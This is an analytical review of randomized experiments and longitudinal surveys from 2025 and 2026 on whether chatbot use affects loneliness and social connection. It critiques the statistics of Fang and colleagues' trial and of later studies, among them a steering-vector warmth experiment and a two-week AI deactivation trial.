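The revised abstract is better than the March version because it states more plainly what the randomized part of the trial found. The title is harder to defend. "Shape" is a causal verb, and the title applies it to the behavior of both AI and humans. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's behavior and detected no effect on the outcomes. They did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so they cannot say what effect the amount of use had. "Extended" is also generous for a trial in which the average participant spent about two and a half hours in total with the chatbot over 28 days.

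After October, OpenAI's public summary still reported the March result that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage". The researchers have since replaced the comparisons behind that statement, and the revised paper no longer supports a claim about the effect of conversation type.

The revised paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Fang and colleagues give the October abstract and the year 2025 on its MIT Media Lab page, but name no journal.

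## 2025 and 2026: experiments that supply what the trial lacked

Fang's trial had no group that used no chatbot and no data from beyond four weeks, and no new analysis could supply either. Other researchers have since run studies with one or the other. In the most informative of these, researchers took AI assistants away from people who already used them.

### Experiments that assigned a chatbot

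In September 2025, shortly before the revised paper came out, Princeton researchers Guingrich and Graziano reported an experiment with a comparison group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness did not differ significantly between the two groups.

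The experiment's result is evidence against a large effect of three weeks with a companion app, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison of scores has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly eight times the association between daily duration and loneliness in Fang's March version. Like Fang's participants, these people had not sought out the chatbot themselves, and they reported their own loneliness.

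Guingrich and Graziano found that chatbot users had a stronger desire for company and support after one week and after two, though not after three. If they compared the groups on all five of their measures at every survey, they ran 18 tests, and about one would reach significance by chance. Their follow-up four weeks later is better evidence about habit. Only 22% of the chatbot users who replied had kept using Replika after the study, while 62% of the game players had kept playing.

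A much larger British experiment varied how the chatbot behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a "dose", meaning the strength of the model's relationship-seeking behavior (such as showing emotion, joking and claiming to have had personal experiences), not the minutes of use.

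The researchers controlled this dose from inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The team trained a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to the activations:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Each participant got a model set to one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1. The model was cold and formal at −1, behaved normally at 0, and was warmest at 1.

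Warmer models made people more attached to them. People who used models with a positive λ scored about six points higher on a 100-point scale than those who used models with a negative λ, both on sadness that the week's conversations were over and on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects peaked at λ = 0.5 and were weaker at the warmest setting. But warmth had no discernible effect on social health, a score that combines loneliness and social connectedness. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

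These results suggest that the null result in Fang's October revision came partly from conditions that were too alike. Fang's engaging voice was GPT-4o with a short written instruction. When Kirk and colleagues tested written instructions on GPT-4o in text, each step up in requested warmth raised its relationship-seeking score by 0.78 points out of ten, compared with 2.39 points when they used the steering vector. With a stronger contrast between chatbots and more participants, Kirk's team found a change in attachment but no detectable change in loneliness, which they measured with the same two questionnaires on social life that Fang and colleagues used.

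Kirk and colleagues also tested the effect of conversation topic, randomly assigning half their participants to emotional topics and half to debates about British policy. The emotional group ended up relying on the chatbot more, by 8.6 points out of 100, and had slightly worse emotional health. The March version instead reported less emotional dependence after personal conversations. But the two measures differ. "Reliance" includes acting on the chatbot's advice, and a conversation about one's career offers more advice to act on than a debate about policy.

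Dropout was a smaller problem than in Fang's trial, since 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, with no difference between conditions. The researchers also measured attachment by behavior as well as self-report, by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. By this measure, people with relationship-seeking models were no more attached on average than people with relationship-avoiding ones. The study still lacks a randomized control group that didn't use the chatbot. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and then none for a month, but the team recruited them for a separate study, so they may have differed from the daily users from the start.

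Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues compared a chatbot with a human stranger in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. According to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, where Li and Dunn work, the team randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another new student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported that loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a student and by around 2% in each of the other two groups.

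The journal group offers a comparison for the average fall in loneliness in Fang's trial, which Ophir and colleagues took to be the trial's main lesson. Loneliness in Fang's trial fell by about 0.02 points a week from a starting average of 2.22, or 0.9% a week. The students who only kept a journal improved by about 1% a week without an assigned chatbot. That improvement may reflect new students settling in, or chance, but a fall of this size does not require a chatbot. The results from the students who texted each other show that a loneliness questionnaire can detect a change within two weeks, so a short trial can find an effect.

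The comparison between chatbot and stranger is less clear-cut. Petrova (2026) noted in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the paired students had briefly met in person before they began texting. Most participants were also not very lonely to begin with. UBC cautions that the study does not show that chatbots are harmful. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but this had not made them less lonely two weeks later.

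### Following people for a year

None of these experiments lasted longer than Fang's. The longer-term evidence comes from surveys of people who chose how much to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, four months later. Those who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated afterward. Folk told 404 Media that the two associations were small and about equal in size.

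That is what one would expect if both sides of the dispute over Fang's trial were partly right. Fang's main model relied on each person's average use over the month, so it could not separate use that came before loneliness from use that came after it. Repeated surveys can separate the two, because if isolation led to chatbot use but not the reverse, a rise in use should not predict later isolation once the model accounts for earlier isolation.

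But something else could still cause both chatbot use and loneliness. For example, a slowly deepening depression could lead a person to a chatbot first and away from friends later. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events to reduce this problem. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that breakups tended to precede a drop in social connection but not an increase in chatbot use. This makes breakups a less likely explanation for associations like Fang's, but it does not exclude gradual changes such as depression. Folk declined to call the pattern a "spiral" because something else could still be causing it.

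The result also depends on the measure. Chatbot use predicted later isolation measured with a single question, but did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Dunn says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that this is because the broader measure captures a stable self-image that a few months of chatbot use would hardly shift. That is plausible, but a single question is also noisier than a full questionnaire, and noise in the earlier score can create a false association, as it could in Fang's trial. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

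Fang's trial included very few regular users of companion apps. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 regular users of one such app, Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17, in standard deviations) and had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured in-person time only at the second survey, so the study cannot show whether using chatbots reduced people's time with others or whether people who already spent little time with others turned to chatbots.

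### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of giving up AI assistants, which Fang's trial could not do because everyone in it had to use a chatbot. Between May and July 2026, they studied 625 people in the United States who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from any device.

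The one-day group served as the control. If its members had not given up AI at all, only the other group would have had the experience of giving something up for a study, and that group might have been more likely to expect a benefit or to quit. Using a one-day control has only a small drawback, since a single day without AI probably changes little.

| Outcome | Difference, 14 days against one day (standard deviations) | p |
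|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Daily social interactions | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socializing | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group and saw more people. The effect on loneliness is small and imprecise. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. The abstract also mentions more time spent socializing. The gap between the groups in that time widened over the two weeks, but the average difference was not significant.

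Emotional attachment is not an obvious explanation, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace ordinary contact, since a person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe does not ask a relative. In the abstainers' written comments, about 8% described turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. Displacement would matter for Fang's trial too, but five minutes of assigned conversation a day replaces much less human contact than an assistant that people use for work, shopping and advice.

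*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) has the kind of causal headline that went beyond the evidence in March 2025. Random assignment makes such a headline much easier to defend here, though participants gave up other AI assistants as well as ChatGPT.

### Awareness, self-report and dropout

Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or for two weeks. Someone who has gone without a useful tool for 14 days may expect to benefit, pay more attention to things like lunch with a colleague, and report feeling less lonely. The browser extension could confirm that people stayed off ChatGPT, but the researchers relied on participants' own reports of how lonely they were and how many people they saw. Fang's trial has the same weakness, but it may be worse in this experiment because Fang's participants had less reason to guess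 which condition should make them feel better.

Two findings are evidence against this explanation, though neither is decisive. People who wanted to report a benefit would probably have reported better moods too, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing. The gap in daily social interactions also widened gradually, which fits a change in habits better than a fixed tendency to give flattering answers. An independent record of contact, such as calls or time spent near other people's phones, would be better evidence.

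More people dropped out of the control group, where 74% completed the survey after two weeks, compared with 86% of the abstainers, perhaps because the abstainers could earn an $80 bonus and the control group $5.71. If the people who left the control group had become less lonely than those who stayed, the break would look better than it was. To produce a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, those who left would need to have improved by about 0.4 standard deviations more than those who stayed (0.26 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10), assuming that the abstainers who left were typical of their group. That is a large difference for two weeks, so dropout probably explains at most part of the result.

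As in Fang's trial, the researchers had some choice in how to analyze the data. Zhao and colleagues had registered a comparison of final scores adjusted for the baseline, but they based their main results on a model using all the surveys. They disclose the change and report that the registered type of analysis, weighted to account for dropout, gave estimates of similar size. They did not correct the main loneliness result for multiple tests because they had registered it as a separate hypothesis. A Bonferroni correction for the three primary outcomes would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, and the result would not be significant.

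The sample excludes people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, a group likely to include the most dependent users. A grant from OpenAI paid for participants' compensation. The researchers say the company had no role in the design or analysis, whereas in Fang's trial four of the co-authors worked at OpenAI.

Two weeks after the break ended, the abstainers were still less lonely than the control group, but they also reported using AI less. ChatGPT records, which only some participants shared, showed no significant difference in use. The break may have had a lasting effect, or the abstainers may have been less lonely because they were still using AI less. The estimated difference in loneliness was larger than the earlier one (−0.16 against −0.10), but the increase is well within the margin of error and only 442 of the 625 participants answered this survey, so there is no good evidence that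 the benefit grew.

### Why the result does not confirm Fang's coefficients

The experiment makes harm from chatbot use more plausible, but it doesn't prove that Fang's correlation was causal, because the two β values measure different things. Fang's 0.03 is in points on the loneliness scale and compares participants who all used a chatbot but whose daily time with it differed by one standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues' −0.10 is in standard deviations of loneliness and compares two weeks of abstention with ordinary use.

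The two results match poorly when put on the same scale. If one standard deviation of daily duration in Fang's trial was about 2.5 minutes, as assumed earlier, the March coefficient amounts to 0.012 points per minute. Someone who gave up 15 minutes a day should then become 0.18 points less lonely, or about 0.23 standard deviations. Most participants in the newer experiment presumably gave up more than the minimum of 15 minutes, yet their loneliness fell by less than half as much relative to the control group. This doesn't support the size of Fang's coefficient, but it doesn't refute it either, because the calculation assumes a linear relationship well beyond most of her data, and two weeks may not be enough to undo the effects of years of use.

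Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test by checking whether heavier users benefited more from stopping, as they should if each extra minute adds to loneliness. They found no sign of this (β = 0.002, p = 0.965). The p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.09, so if a unit of daily time is one standard deviation, the result doesn't rule out an effect the size of Fang's (0.04 standard deviations). People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more (β = −0.109, p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, in which case minutes per day may be the wrong measure of exposure. But people choose when to open an account, just as they choose how long to talk, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

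The experiment provides even less evidence about the larger associations in Fang's trial, those with emotional dependence and problematic use. Zhao and colleagues did not report on emotional dependence. Two weeks after the break, the abstainers had slightly less problematic use than the control group, but the difference was not significant (β = −0.12, p = 0.079).
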